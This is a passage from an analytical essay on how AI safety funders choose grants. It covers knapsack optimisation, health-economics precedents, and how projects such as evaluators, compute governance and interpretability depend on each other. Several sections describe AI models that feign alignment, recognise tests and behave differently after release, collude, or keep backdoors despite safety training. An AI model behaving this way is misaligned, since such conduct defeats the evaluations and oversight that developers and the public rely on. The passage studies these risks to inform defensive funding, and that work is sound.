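The repaired rule can still lose almost half of the achievable value. Suppose the funder with $100 million can choose among a $52 million project worth 10.6 points and two $50 million projects worth 10 points each. The $52 million project has the highest ratio of points to cost, and funding it leaves too little money for either of the others. It is also the best single project, so the funder gets 10.6 points whether it follows the ranking or picks the best single project. Funding the two $50 million projects would have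 given it 20 points.

### The loss when every project is a small share of the budget

In all of these examples, some project costs at least half the budget. Chekuri and Fox prove a much better guarantee for smaller projects. If no project costs more than a share *e* of the budget, the ranking rule achieves at least (1 − *e*) of the optimum, even without the repair.

Again, let *k* be the first project that doesn't fit. At that point the funder has less than *c*ₖ left. Since *c*ₖ is at most *eB*, the funder has spent more than (1 − *e*)*B*. Let *A* be the average benefit per dollar spent so far. The funder's benefit is then at least *A* × (1 − *e*)*B*.

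The remaining money could not have earned more than *A* per dollar. Even if the funder could buy fractions of projects, the best use of that money would be part of project *k*, whose ratio is no higher than those of the projects before it. The optimum is therefore at most *A* × *B*, and the funder achieves at least 1 − *e* of it. If the funder skips project *k* and funds a later one that fits, the total can only rise.

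A funder that commits $1 billion and whose largest grant is $160 million therefore loses at most 16% by ranking. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking in 2026 is on about this scale. The share *e* has to cover rejected proposals as well as grants made. If the funder had rejected a $400 million proposal because it didn't fit in the remaining budget, the guarantee would allow a loss of up to 40%.

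Smaller funds can have the same problem with much smaller projects. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* programme awards about $5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to a little over $300,000. If the largest request is $300,000, a $5 million fund can lose at most 6% by following a ranking, but a single $2 million proposal raises the maximum loss to 40%.

A loss of nearly 40% is possible. Suppose the $5 million fund receives these four proposals.

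| Proposal | Cost | Risk points | Risk points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | $0.1 million | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| Research team A | $1.5 million | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Research team B | $1.5 million | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Testing laboratory | $2 million | 1.98 | 0.99 |

Working down the list, the fund pays for the workshop and both research teams, which together remove 3.12 points. It has $1.9 million left, and the laboratory costs $2 million. If the fund had skipped the $100,000 workshop, despite its excellent ratio, it could have afforded the laboratory and removed 4.98 points in total. Following the ranking therefore removes 37% fewer points than the optimum.

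The loss would be much smaller if the fund also had many small, slightly worse proposals. If it could spend the last $1.9 million on small grants at 0.9 points per million, it would gain another 1.71 points and finish with 4.83, 3% below the optimum. So a large loss happens only when a big project just fails to fit and there are too few decent small projects to use up the remaining money.

A funder can calculate a tighter limit on its loss for its own list. It multiplies the money left when the first project fails to fit by that project's ratio, then subtracts what it achieves with that money instead. For the fund with the extra small grants, the limit is 1.9 × 0.99 − 1.71, or about 0.17 points, compared with a true loss of 0.15.

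Chekuri and Fox also state the guarantee in terms of benefit. If no project provides more than a share *e* of the optimal total benefit, ranking loses at most that share, whatever the projects cost. Leaving out an expensive project that achieves little loses little benefit. Both versions assume that the total benefit is the sum of the projects' separate benefits, and only weaker guarantees are available when projects interact.

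### Finding the exact answer

A funder with a few dozen proposals can avoid even these losses, because a computer can find the best set almost at once. With 20 proposals, there are about a million possible sets, and a program can check them all. With 40 there are about a trillion, so it is better to use *dynamic programming*, which solves the problem for smaller budgets and shorter lists, then uses those results to build the full answer.

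Suppose a fund has $5 million and three proposals. Proposal P costs $1 million and is worth 3 points, Q costs $2 million and is worth 5, and R costs $3 million and is worth 7. The ratios are 3, 2.5 and about 2.3 points per million dollars. Under the ranking rule, the fund chooses P and Q for 8 points and has $2 million left.

Each cell below gives the greatest number of points available from the proposals in that row with the budget in that column.

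| Proposals considered | $0 | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million | $4 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| P and Q | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| P, Q and R | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The program fills in each cell with the better of two options. It can leave out the newest proposal, which gives the score in the cell directly above, or include it, which gives the proposal's points plus the best score in the row above for the remaining money. For the last cell, leaving out R gives 8 points. Including R gives 7 points and leaves $2 million, which adds 5 points from the row above, for a total of 12. The best set is therefore Q and R, and the ranking's choice scores a third less.

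In symbols, if *V*(*j*, *w*) is the best total from the first *j* proposals with budget *w*, then

*V*(*j*, *w*) = the larger of *V*(*j* − 1, *w*) and *V*(*j* − 1, *w* − *c*ⱼ) + *b*ⱼ,

where the second option is available only if *c*ⱼ is at most *w*. For 40 proposals and a budget of $100 million, with costs in steps of $100,000, the table has 40 rows and about 1,000 columns. Filling in 40,000 cells takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

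Computer scientists nevertheless class the knapsack problem as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every possible list. Filling in the table can be slow because it has a column for every possible budget. As Klein explains, a number can be enormous and still take only a few digits to write, and each extra digit of precision in the costs makes the table ten times as wide. A funder who rounds costs to the nearest $100,000 doesn't have this problem.

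A funder who wants exact costs can round the benefits instead. With 40 proposals, a largest benefit of 15 points and a tolerance of 1%, the program rounds every benefit down to a multiple of 0.01 × 15 ÷ 40, or 0.00375 points. Each chosen project loses less than 0.00375 points, so the whole set loses less than 0.15. The optimum is at least 15 points, because the funder could choose the 15-point project alone, so the loss is below 1%. Chekuri and Fox show that the number of steps is then proportional to the cube of the number of proposals, divided by the tolerance, which here is 40³ ÷ 0.01, or about 6.4 million.

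Chekuri and Fox also describe a method that combines trial and error with ranking, and a simplified version can be worked out by hand. Suppose a funder has three large proposals and a long list of requests for at most $1 million each. There are eight ways to accept or reject the large proposals. For each combination it can afford, the funder spends the remaining money on the small grants in ranked order, then compares the total values. One of these combinations has the same large projects as the best possible portfolio, and its total falls short of the optimum by less than the value of one small grant.

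### The dispute in health economics

Health economists argued about indivisibility in the 1990s. They rank treatments by cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health or the equivalent in longer but less healthy life. In *Cost effectiveness/utility analyses* (1992), Birch and Gafni argued that the field's decision rules don't achieve their stated goals, partly because the rules fail when a health service can't buy part of a programme. They wanted analysts to use integer programming, which solves problems with whole-number choices, including the 0-1 knapsack. In *Cost-effectiveness ratios* (1994), they added that the league tables then spreading through medical journals were inadequate for deciding how to use resources more efficiently.

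Magnus Johannesson and Milton Weinstein replied in 1993. (Weinstein had proved the critical-ratio rule with Zeckhauser twenty years earlier.) They accepted the point about indivisibility as valid but well known. They rejected most of the other objections and said that Birch and Gafni's examples misused the ratios, partly by treating different versions of one programme as independent programmes.

Confusing average with marginal value is also an easy mistake to make with grant proposals. Suppose an applicant offers a small version of a project that costs $10 million and removes 5 points, and a large version that costs $30 million and removes 9. The ranking should list the upgrade separately, as 4 points for $20 million.

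Johannesson and Weinstein also faulted the examples for keeping options that analysts should have excluded. But part of the standard procedure for excluding options assumes that they are divisible. Suppose the applicant adds a medium version that costs $20 million and removes 5.5 points. Analysts would normally exclude it, because a health service could give half the patients the small version and half the large one, removing 7 points for the same $20 million. A funder can't build half of each laboratory. If it has exactly $20 million and no other proposals, the medium version is its best choice. In an integer programme, the funder keeps all three versions and adds a constraint that it can choose at most one.

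Neither side's argument shows how much health a service loses by ignoring indivisibility. Sendi and Al (2003), in *Revisiting the decision rule of cost-effectiveness analysis under certainty and uncertainty*, argue that health programmes can't be completely divisible because patients aren't, and recommend integer programming for this reason. Patients are indivisible, but the cost of treating one is far too small a share of the budget to matter. If treating one patient costs £10,000 and the budget is £100 million, *e* and the largest possible loss are both 0.01%.

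Fairness can enlarge the unit that must be funded whole. Epstein, Chalabi and colleagues (2005), in *Mathematical programming for the optimal allocation of health care resources*, measured what a health service gives up by treating everyone in a patient group alike. They used data from three appraisals for the English health service, covering influenza drugs, rituximab for a type of lymphoma, and a long-acting insulin for diabetes. Their model chose a treatment for each patient group, with costs and benefits over 15 years and the same spending limit each year. They first let the model give the better treatment to only part of a group, then required an all-or-nothing choice for particular groups.

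For type 1 diabetes, with 117,000 existing patients, the requirement led to a loss of 520 QALYs. Some of these patients had been getting the better insulin, and under the requirement none did. Some of the money went to other groups, but their health gains didn't make up for the loss. For the 1,243 lymphoma patients under 60, the same requirement led to a loss of 19 QALYs. Imposing it on every group led to no greater loss than imposing it on type 1 diabetes alone.

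The loss was therefore much larger for the larger group, as expected from the (1 − *e*) guarantee. It was still modest, because 520 QALYs equals about a day and a half of full health for each of the 117,000 patients. The loss also comes from a choice about fairness, which a health service could reverse, whereas half a laboratory is useless whatever the funder thinks is fair.

McKenna, Chalabi and colleagues (2008), in *Budgetary Policies and Available Actions*, report that many studies reach the general conclusion that the standard rules can still be optimal with a single budget if indivisibilities are small relative to that budget. They are more worried about uncertain costs. Sendi and Al had proposed maximising expected health while limiting the chance of overspending to some level, such as 5%. McKenna and colleagues object that nobody can say what the level should be. If it is zero and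 costs have no upper limit, the health service can't safely fund anything. In their numerical example, where every treatment is divisible, a strict £25 million budget with no opportunity to revise plans loses 6.9% of the health benefits, which is more than many funders would lose to indivisibility.

### Nine preventive services

Wang, Haddix and colleagues (1999), in *The Role of Resource Allocation Models in Selecting Clinical Preventive Services*, compared a ranking with a 0-1 programme for a hypothetical health plan with 100,000 members. The plan could offer any of nine services, such as cancer screening and advice on exercise. The two methods could give different health results when the budget was tight, but the results became more similar as the budget grew.

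The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of indivisibility, because the two methods count costs differently. The 0-1 programme counts only the price of each service, while the ranking also subtracts the medical bills that the service prevents. The input data allow a cleaner test that uses the price for both. Multiplying the number of people who would receive each service by its price gives the total cost, and multiplying that number by the life-years saved per person gives the total life-years saved.

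| Service | Cost | Life-years saved | Life-years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on physical activity | $248,000 | 3,528 | 14.25 |
| Influenza immunisation | $56,000 | 587 | 10.55 |
| Cervical cancer screening | $262,000 | 302 | 1.15 |
| Advice on tobacco | $132,000 | 132 | 1.00 |
| Tuberculosis screening | $18,000 | 14 | 0.80 |
| Colorectal cancer screening | $175,000 | 84 | 0.48 |
| Breast cancer screening | $602,000 | 254 | 0.42 |
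| HIV screening in pregnancy | $38,000 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Hepatitis B screening in pregnancy | $43,000 | 2 | 0.06 |

With $1.48 million, a planner who follows the ranking funds the first six services and has $590,000 left. Breast cancer screening costs about $12,000 more than the remaining money, so the planner skips it and adds the two cheap services at the bottom of the ranking, saving about 4,650 life-years in total. The best selection drops tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis B screening to fund breast cancer screening, and saves about 4,890 life-years in total.

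The ranking loses 4.8%, the largest percentage loss at any budget on this list. The (1 − *e*) guarantee is much looser, allowing a loss of up to 41%, because breast cancer screening takes 41% of the budget. The guarantee based on benefit is much closer to the actual loss, because screening provides only about 5% of the life-years in the optimum. Exercise advice and influenza immunisation provide 84%, and any sensible method would choose those two.

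AI safety funders may fare worse. A funder whose most expensive proposals are also its most valuable can lose a great deal when one of them doesn't fit within the remaining budget. For the $100 million funder, the best choice was the large project alone, and the guarantee based on benefit would not have limited the loss at all.

### When small changes in the estimates matter

The estimates behind a real ranking are uncertain, and a small revision can change the order. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Group-Based Resource Allocation Model for the Fractional Knapsack Problem*, shows that such a revision can move the whole budget from one project to another, even when projects are divisible. Suppose two projects have equal benefits, one costs *w* and the other costs slightly more, and the budget is exactly *w*. The best plan gives everything to the cheaper project. If their costs swap, all the money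 moves to the other project, however small the difference in cost.

Most changes in order have no such effect. The order of two projects doesn't matter if the funder can afford both, or if both rank far below the point where the money runs out. It matters when the budget runs out between projects with nearly equal ratios. Even then, if projects are divisible, the order hardly affects the total benefit, because the money does nearly as much good in either project, though it matters more to the applicants.

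When projects are indivisible, swapping two of them in the ranking can change the total a lot. Suppose a funder has $60 million left and two proposals to consider. Project X costs $35 million and removes 7.1 points, and Y costs $60 million and removes 12. X has the slightly higher ratio, 0.203 points per million dollars against 0.200, so the funder chooses X and can no longer afford Y. If a reviewer lowers the estimate for X to 6.9 points, its ratio drops to 0.197 and the funder chooses Y. A 3% cut in one estimate has raised the total from 7.1 points to 12. If the projects were divisible, the total would have moved only from 12.1 to 12.

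Chakraborty's remedy is to group projects with similar costs and benefits, rank the groups, and share the money within a group without ranking its members. Each member gets the same fraction of its full cost, unless it reaches its own limit first. If the groups' ratios don't overlap, the only loss is in the group where the budget runs out. When the members of that group have equal benefits, the loss is at most (*h* − *l*)/(*h* + *l*) of the group's full benefit, where *h* and *l* are the highest and lowest costs. For example, if two equally good projects cost $10 million and $11 million and the funder has $10 million, sharing the money pays for 10/21 of each. The funder gets 20/21 of one project's benefit, a loss of about 5%.

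When projects must be funded whole, equal sharing can be the worst response to a near-tie, because 10/21 of a laboratory may achieve nothing. The funder should instead compare whole sets of projects. In the example with X and Y, this comparison favours Y both before and after the reviewer's change, because 12 points is more than either 7.1 or 6.9. When costs stay fixed, the optimal total benefit never changes by more than the combined size of the changes in the benefit estimates.

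Small errors in cost, however, can greatly change the result, even with exact optimisation. If Y turns out to cost $61 million, the funder can't afford it, and the best available total falls from 12 points to 7.1. A computer will report 7.1 as the optimum without showing that another $1 million would add 4.9 points. The funder can find such cases by rerunning the calculation with a budget a few per cent larger, and can then ask the applicant to lower the price or another donor to cover the difference.

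## Finding which projects need each other and which replace each other

When projects affect each other, the sum of their separate benefits is wrong by an amount called the interaction. Writing *v* for expected benefit, the interaction between projects A and B is

*v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B).

The interaction between two projects is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero for projects that don't affect each other. A list of 20 proposals contains 190 pairs, too many to estimate one by one, but a funder can find most of the important pairs by asking how each project would prevent harm.

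### Layers and parts

Some projects are layers of protection, so harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10%, and two independent layers would each stop half of the failures that reach them. Either layer alone cuts the risk to 5%, and both together cut it to 2.5%. Whichever layer the funder pays for first removes 5 percentage points, and the other removes 2.5. Together they remove 7.5 points, so the interaction is 7.5 − 5 − 5 = −2.5 points, and the layers are substitutes because it is negative.

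In a ranking, each layer gets credit for the full 5 percentage points. Three such layers would get credit for 15 percentage points in total, although the whole risk is only 10 and together they would remove 8.75. If the risk reductions on a funder's list add up to more than the total risk, the funder has probably counted substitutes as independent.

Other projects are parts of one mechanism that works only if every part does. For example, an evaluation team might have to find a dangerous flaw in a model, and a regulator might then have to block the model. If each independently has a 0.2 chance of doing its part, the mechanism works with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A grant that raises one part's chance to 0.8 increases this probability to 0.16, and a second grant that does the same for the other part increases it to 0.64. The second grant adds 0.48, four times the 0.12 that the first adds.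 The parts are complements, but a ranking that scores each grant alone lists both at 0.12.

Both calculations multiply probabilities. With layers, the funder multiplies the chances of failure, and with parts, the chances of success.

To tell which structure a pair has, a funder can imagine that project A has failed. The projects are layers if B could still prevent the harm, and parts if B would be useless. Some pairs are both. For example, a tool for reading a model's internal workings could catch a deceptive model that outside testers had missed, which makes the tool and the testers layers, but the testers might also need the tool to do their job. For a pair like this, it's better to ask directly whether B would be worth more or less if A were certain to work.

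Whether projects need each other or replace each other can change with scale. A first evaluation team may achieve little until a regulator is ready to read its reports, while a fifth team may mostly repeat the work of the other four.

### Layers that fail for the same reason

Layers are worth less together if they have the same weakness. For the two layers that each stop half of failures, the chance that both fail is (1 + *ρ*)/4, where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. The second layer therefore removes 2.5 × (1 − *ρ*) percentage points of the original 10% risk. That is 2.5 points if the failures are uncorrelated, zero if both layers fail in exactly the same cases (*ρ* = 1), and all of the remaining 5 points if the second works whenever the first fails (*ρ* = −1). The second layer has the same standalone value in all three cases, so a ranking by standalone value can't distinguish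 them.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) apply this reasoning to alignment techniques, which are methods of building or training AI systems so that they don't cause harm. They compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance of failure is still 10%, so the other nine add no protection to the first.

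They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures differ from those of existing ones. If the current technique fails 10% of the time, adding another that fails equally rarely but in the same cases leaves the combined failure rate at 10%. Adding one that fails half the time, but independently of the first, cuts the rate to 5%.

Dung and Mai check seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail:

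- Developers won't accept the technique's costs.
- AI capabilities jump suddenly or go far beyond human level.
- Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow training on something harmful, such as insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training generalises badly to new situations.

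The last column below counts the weaknesses that each technique shares with AI feedback, as an example of a technique already in use.

| Technique | How it works | Possible causes of failure | Shared with AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | A model rates answers against written principles, and training rewards the better ones | 6 | – |
| Human feedback | People rate the answers instead | 5 | 5 |
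| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | 5 to 6 | 5 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
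| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 |

The ranges cover conditions that Dung and Mai mark as unclear. They also cover a discrepancy over iterated amplification, where Dung and Mai warn of deception and collusion in their text but not in their table.

By this count, weak-to-strong training covers no new gaps for a developer that already uses AI feedback. Representation engineering covers four of the six gaps, all except deception and bad generalisation. Debate covers only deception, so using it with representation engineering leaves only bad generalisation uncovered. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two.

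Cost is a special case because a layer can make up for another's weaknesses only if developers use it. If debate proves too expensive, developers will drop it, and representation engineering will again be exposed to deception. Dung and Mai are unsure how much debate would cost and say it is an open question whether it works in practice. Debate may also be hard to add to the way companies now train models because, like iterated amplification, it assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering all fit current training methods.

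Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. The seven conditions are not equally likely, so a count of them is only a rough guide to correlation. However, they cite some experimental evidence of joint failure from Hubinger and colleagues, who studied a language model with a "backdoor" that made it misbehave whenever a prompt contained a specific trigger. Human feedback, further training on good answers and adversarial training could all fail to remove the backdoor, even when used together.

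A shared cause can change how much each grant adds. Suppose political conditions decide whether an evaluation office and a regulator do their jobs, so that the more reliable one succeeds whenever the less reliable one does. The chance that both succeed is then the lower of their two chances. If both start at 0.2, a grant that raises one to 0.8 leaves the chance of both succeeding at 0.2, and a second grant that raises the other to 0.8 lifts it to 0.8. The total gain is 0.6, the same as for independent parts, but all of it comes from the second grant.

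### What evaluation organisations depend on

Evaluators can test a public product without anyone's help, but they will sometimes need access to the system, according to *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) by NTIA, a United States government agency. Models have since become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless in a test it recognises and behave differently after release. It argues that evaluators therefore need access to a model's internals, known as "white-box" access.

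Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release misses risks that arise while the company uses it internally, as well as weaknesses in the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but that doesn't affect its argument about timing.

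Developers gave evaluators much more access in 2026. The nonprofit evaluator METR ran a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text that models write while working through a problem). In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace.

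In November, METR published its first results from a high-access assessment of Anthropic. It had seen a private version of the company's August risk report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Access therefore let outsiders form their own view, which differed from Anthropic's on this important point.

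According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders could check much less of the reasoning. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

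By contrast, an October review of another part of the same risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The two reviews cover different subjects, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the right to publish matters more as evaluators see more. Access and publication rights are complements if the purpose is to let outsiders judge the evidence.

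Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing evidence about risk. Published evidence lets rival companies copy safety practices that work, lets independent scientists join the discussion of standards, and makes it easier to spot an evaluator that is too friendly to the company. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, also thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify cleanly and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. If this is right, audits can't do much without research on measurement and standards, so a funder who pays only for auditors is funding only part of what is needed.

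Evaluators also need skill and independence. Anthropic says they should have expertise in assessing frontier models, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, also calls for repeatable tests. The rule against financial dependence means evaluators need outside funding too.

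Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR falls short on independence, staffing and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges wrote this in September, a month before the access began. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against the bleakest reading, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority.

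Demand for auditors is now documented. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. However, these pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

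When demand for outside evaluators is voluntary, a company may contract for less than it pledged. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment, although they may meet OpenAI's weaker commitment to the White House.

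Claims about whether an auditor's warning will change a company's decision still rest mostly on argument. *Evaluating AI capabilities*, by the campaign group Torchbearer Community, reports its co-founder Gabriel Alfour's argument that even trustworthy warnings matter only if someone is required to act on them. The group says no meaningful regulation yet halts a model because of its evaluation results. A company could still act on a warning voluntarily, but work on enforcement would probably make every evaluator more valuable.

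The pledges can raise or lower the value of funding evaluators. If the chance that companies admit an evaluator rises from 0.3 to 0.9, that triples the value of any given improvement in the evaluator's skill, if everything else stays the same. But if companies now pay for enough competent auditors themselves, another team funded by philanthropy may replace work that would have happened anyway. The funder would then do better to pay for something companies are unlikely to buy, such as research on standards or an auditor that takes no company money.

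### What compute-governance infrastructure depends on

Besides a chip register, compute-governance infrastructure can include location checks, which test whether a chip is where its owner says it is. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds or less means at most 1,000 kilometres of fibre separate the chip from the server. The check requires servers in suitable places and a secret key that the owner can't copy to a decoy.

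The register and the location checks are complements. With only a register, an owner can move a chip abroad and leave its entry unchanged. Location checks tell the authorities where the responding chips are, but without a register they can't tell that others are missing.

Both also need a rule to enforce. Suppose several governments agree to limit large training runs. Chip records could help show whether each side is complying, but without an agreement or some other legal limit, there is no breach for the records to reveal. Governments may also never sign an agreement that nobody can verify. Even with an agreement and chip records, someone must be willing to penalize violations. Cotra argues that lowering the risk of permanently losing control of AI will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the whole industry and internationally. That is an argument for enforcement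 in general, and chip records are only one possible means.

Each way of catching a violator can catch some that the others miss, but several may share a weakness. In an invented example, a register covers 80% of chips, and a location check catches three quarters of secret training runs on registered chips, or 60% of all secret runs. Adding a second check that works equally well on registered chips, and independently of the first, would raise the total to 75%. More checks of this kind could never raise it above 80%, because they all miss runs on unregistered chips. If tips from company staff independently caught 60% of secret runs, whatever chips they used, adding tips instead of the second check would raise the total to 84%.

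Embedded evaluators could be another such layer. Gyges quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Pacing commitments are promises to slow AI development. Evaluators inside a company might notice a forbidden training run on properly registered chips, and chip records might reveal one at a company that refuses to admit evaluators. Because each covers a case the other misses, they overlap less than two kinds of chip check would.

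The evidence for dependencies in compute governance comes from how the tools would work, and it is weaker than METR's published record of what access allowed and what Anthropic redacted. A funder can be fairly confident that a location check needs a list of chips, but should be much less confident about how much either would raise the chance of an agreement.

### What interpretability programmes depend on

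Interpretability research prevents harm only when someone uses the results. An interpretability programme needs capable models to study, tools that people outside the programme can run, and a developer or evaluator who will act on the findings. Evaluators also need access to capable models, so a developer that opens its models to outsiders can raise the value of both interpretability and evaluation projects.

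Apollo's case for white-box access suggests a closer link. If models behave well only because they recognise a test, evaluators need evidence that doesn't depend on behaviour. Interpretability tools might supply it, in which case the tools and the access would make each other more useful. But Apollo's argument directly supports only the need for access. Evaluators can also learn a lot from internal material they can read without special tools, such as chains of thought or a company's monitoring records. To that extent, the programme and ordinary access are substitutes.

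There is some evidence of demand. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is one of the four assessors in the agreements that Mowshowitz discusses. According to FutureSearch's forecasts, many laboratories and government institutes privately use tools from Transluce, a research group. Neither fact shows that the results have changed a decision about a model, but both are better evidence of usable tools than a programme's own plans.

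As a safeguard, interpretability may be less independent of behavioural tests than it looks. Dung and Mai think a model that becomes deceptive early in training might be able to trick representation engineering, and such a model could also mislead a behavioural test. They say a deeper understanding of a network's mechanisms might expose the deception, but that this isn't guaranteed. A funder comparing two interpretability proposals should ask each applicant how the method would perform on a model that is trying to hide something, because a method that works only on honest models adds little to existing tests, however well it works on them.

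### The multiplicative model

The model of parts treats each grant as one large improvement. Economists have a smoother version, the Cobb–Douglas production function, which they first used to relate a country's output to its labour and capital. Applied to spending *E* on evaluation and *C* on enforcement, it gives

*Y* = *A* × *E*^*α* × *C*^*β*,

where *Y* is the benefit and *A* stands for everything else that affects it. The exponents are *output elasticities*. If *α* is 0.6, spending 1% more on evaluation raises the benefit by about 0.6%.

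Another dollar adds *αY*/*E* in evaluation and *βY*/*C* in enforcement. These amounts are equal at the best split of a fixed budget, so *E*/*C* = *α*/*β*. With elasticities of 0.6 and 0.3, the best split is two dollars on evaluation for each dollar on enforcement. With $30 million and *A* set to 1, different splits give these results.

| Evaluation | Enforcement | Benefit | Loss compared with the best split |
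|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $10 million | 12.0 | – |
| $15 million | $15 million | 11.4 | 5% |
| $10 million | $20 million | 9.8 | 19% |
| $29 million | $1 million | 7.5 | 37% |
| $30 million | $0 | 0 | 100% |

An even split loses only 5%, so a funder doesn't need precise elasticities. The serious mistake is to leave one area with almost nothing.

The main objection is that the amounts in the formula are everyone's spending, and most funders are too small to shift the overall mix. Suppose the field already spends $900 million on evaluation and $100 million on enforcement, and a new funder has $30 million. With the same elasticities, another dollar for enforcement is worth 4.5 times as much as one for evaluation. After the funder has given all $30 million to enforcement, the next dollar there is still worth about 3.5 times as much. Reaching the two-to-one ratio would take $350 million.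 The funder should therefore put everything into the area where another dollar is worth more at the current mix, just as it would if the effects of the two areas simply added up.

The objection is even stronger for broad causes. Cutting the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9% would be an enormous achievement, but it would raise the chance of survival only from 90% to 91%, making other work whose benefits depend on survival about 1% more valuable. Diminishing returns within each cause usually matter much more than an interaction of that size.

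It is weaker when one funder can change several parts of a narrow mechanism. A $5 million grant would hardly alter the world's spending on AI regulation, but it might pay for most of the work on one audit standard, and another grant might train most of the people able to apply it. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving may also be able to shift the mix of work across a whole field.

The formula has other limits. Elasticities usually change as spending changes, so a split that is right today may be wrong after a few large grants. With exponents below 1, the formula also assumes diminishing returns within each area, so it can't describe projects with a threshold. For those, a funder has to compare whole sets of projects.

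### Diversification is a separate argument

A different argument for spreading money comes from finance. Investors don't put all their savings into the share with the highest expected return, because they could lose everything. Similarly, an AI safety field that backs only its most promising approach has nothing left if that approach fails.

Investors diversify to reduce *variance*, the spread of possible results around the average, and accept a lower expected return in exchange. A funder who wants to minimise the probability of catastrophe does not have this reason to diversify, because that probability is already an average over the ways its grants might turn out.

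Suppose the risk is 20% and one programme has a 10% chance of cutting it by 10 percentage points if it gets the whole budget. On average, the risk falls to 19%. If the funder instead splits the budget between two independent programmes, each with a 10% chance of cutting the risk by 5 percentage points, the average risk is still 19%, although the chance of achieving nothing falls from 90% to 81%. If the second programme has only an 8% chance of success, splitting the budget leaves the average risk at 19.1%, which is worse than giving it all to the first.

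Funders who don't care about variance still have good reasons to spread their money. Returns may diminish within each programme, several small attempts may show where to spend next, and researchers may do their best work in different fields. Dung and Mai's argument for using techniques with different weaknesses also holds for these funders. When any one layer of protection can stop a catastrophe, choosing layers that fail in different conditions lowers the chance that all of them fail, and so lowers the expected risk.

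Complementarity can be a reason to concentrate funding on one route. Suppose two independent routes could each prevent a catastrophe. Each route has two parts that must both work, and each part independently has a 0.2 chance of working. The funder can afford to raise that chance to 0.8 for two parts. If it improves one part of each route, each route works with probability 0.16, and the chance that at least one works is about 0.29. If it improves both parts of the same route, the chance is about 0.65.

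## Choosing a set of projects that depend on each other

The funder has to compare whole sets of projects because what one project adds depends on which others the funder pays for. If *v*(*S*) is the expected benefit of funding the set *S*, and *c*(*S*) is its cost, the funder wants the set with the greatest *v*(*S*) that costs no more than the budget *B*. The 0-1 knapsack problem is the special case in which *v*(*S*) is the sum of the projects' separate benefits.

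### Submodular and supermodular value

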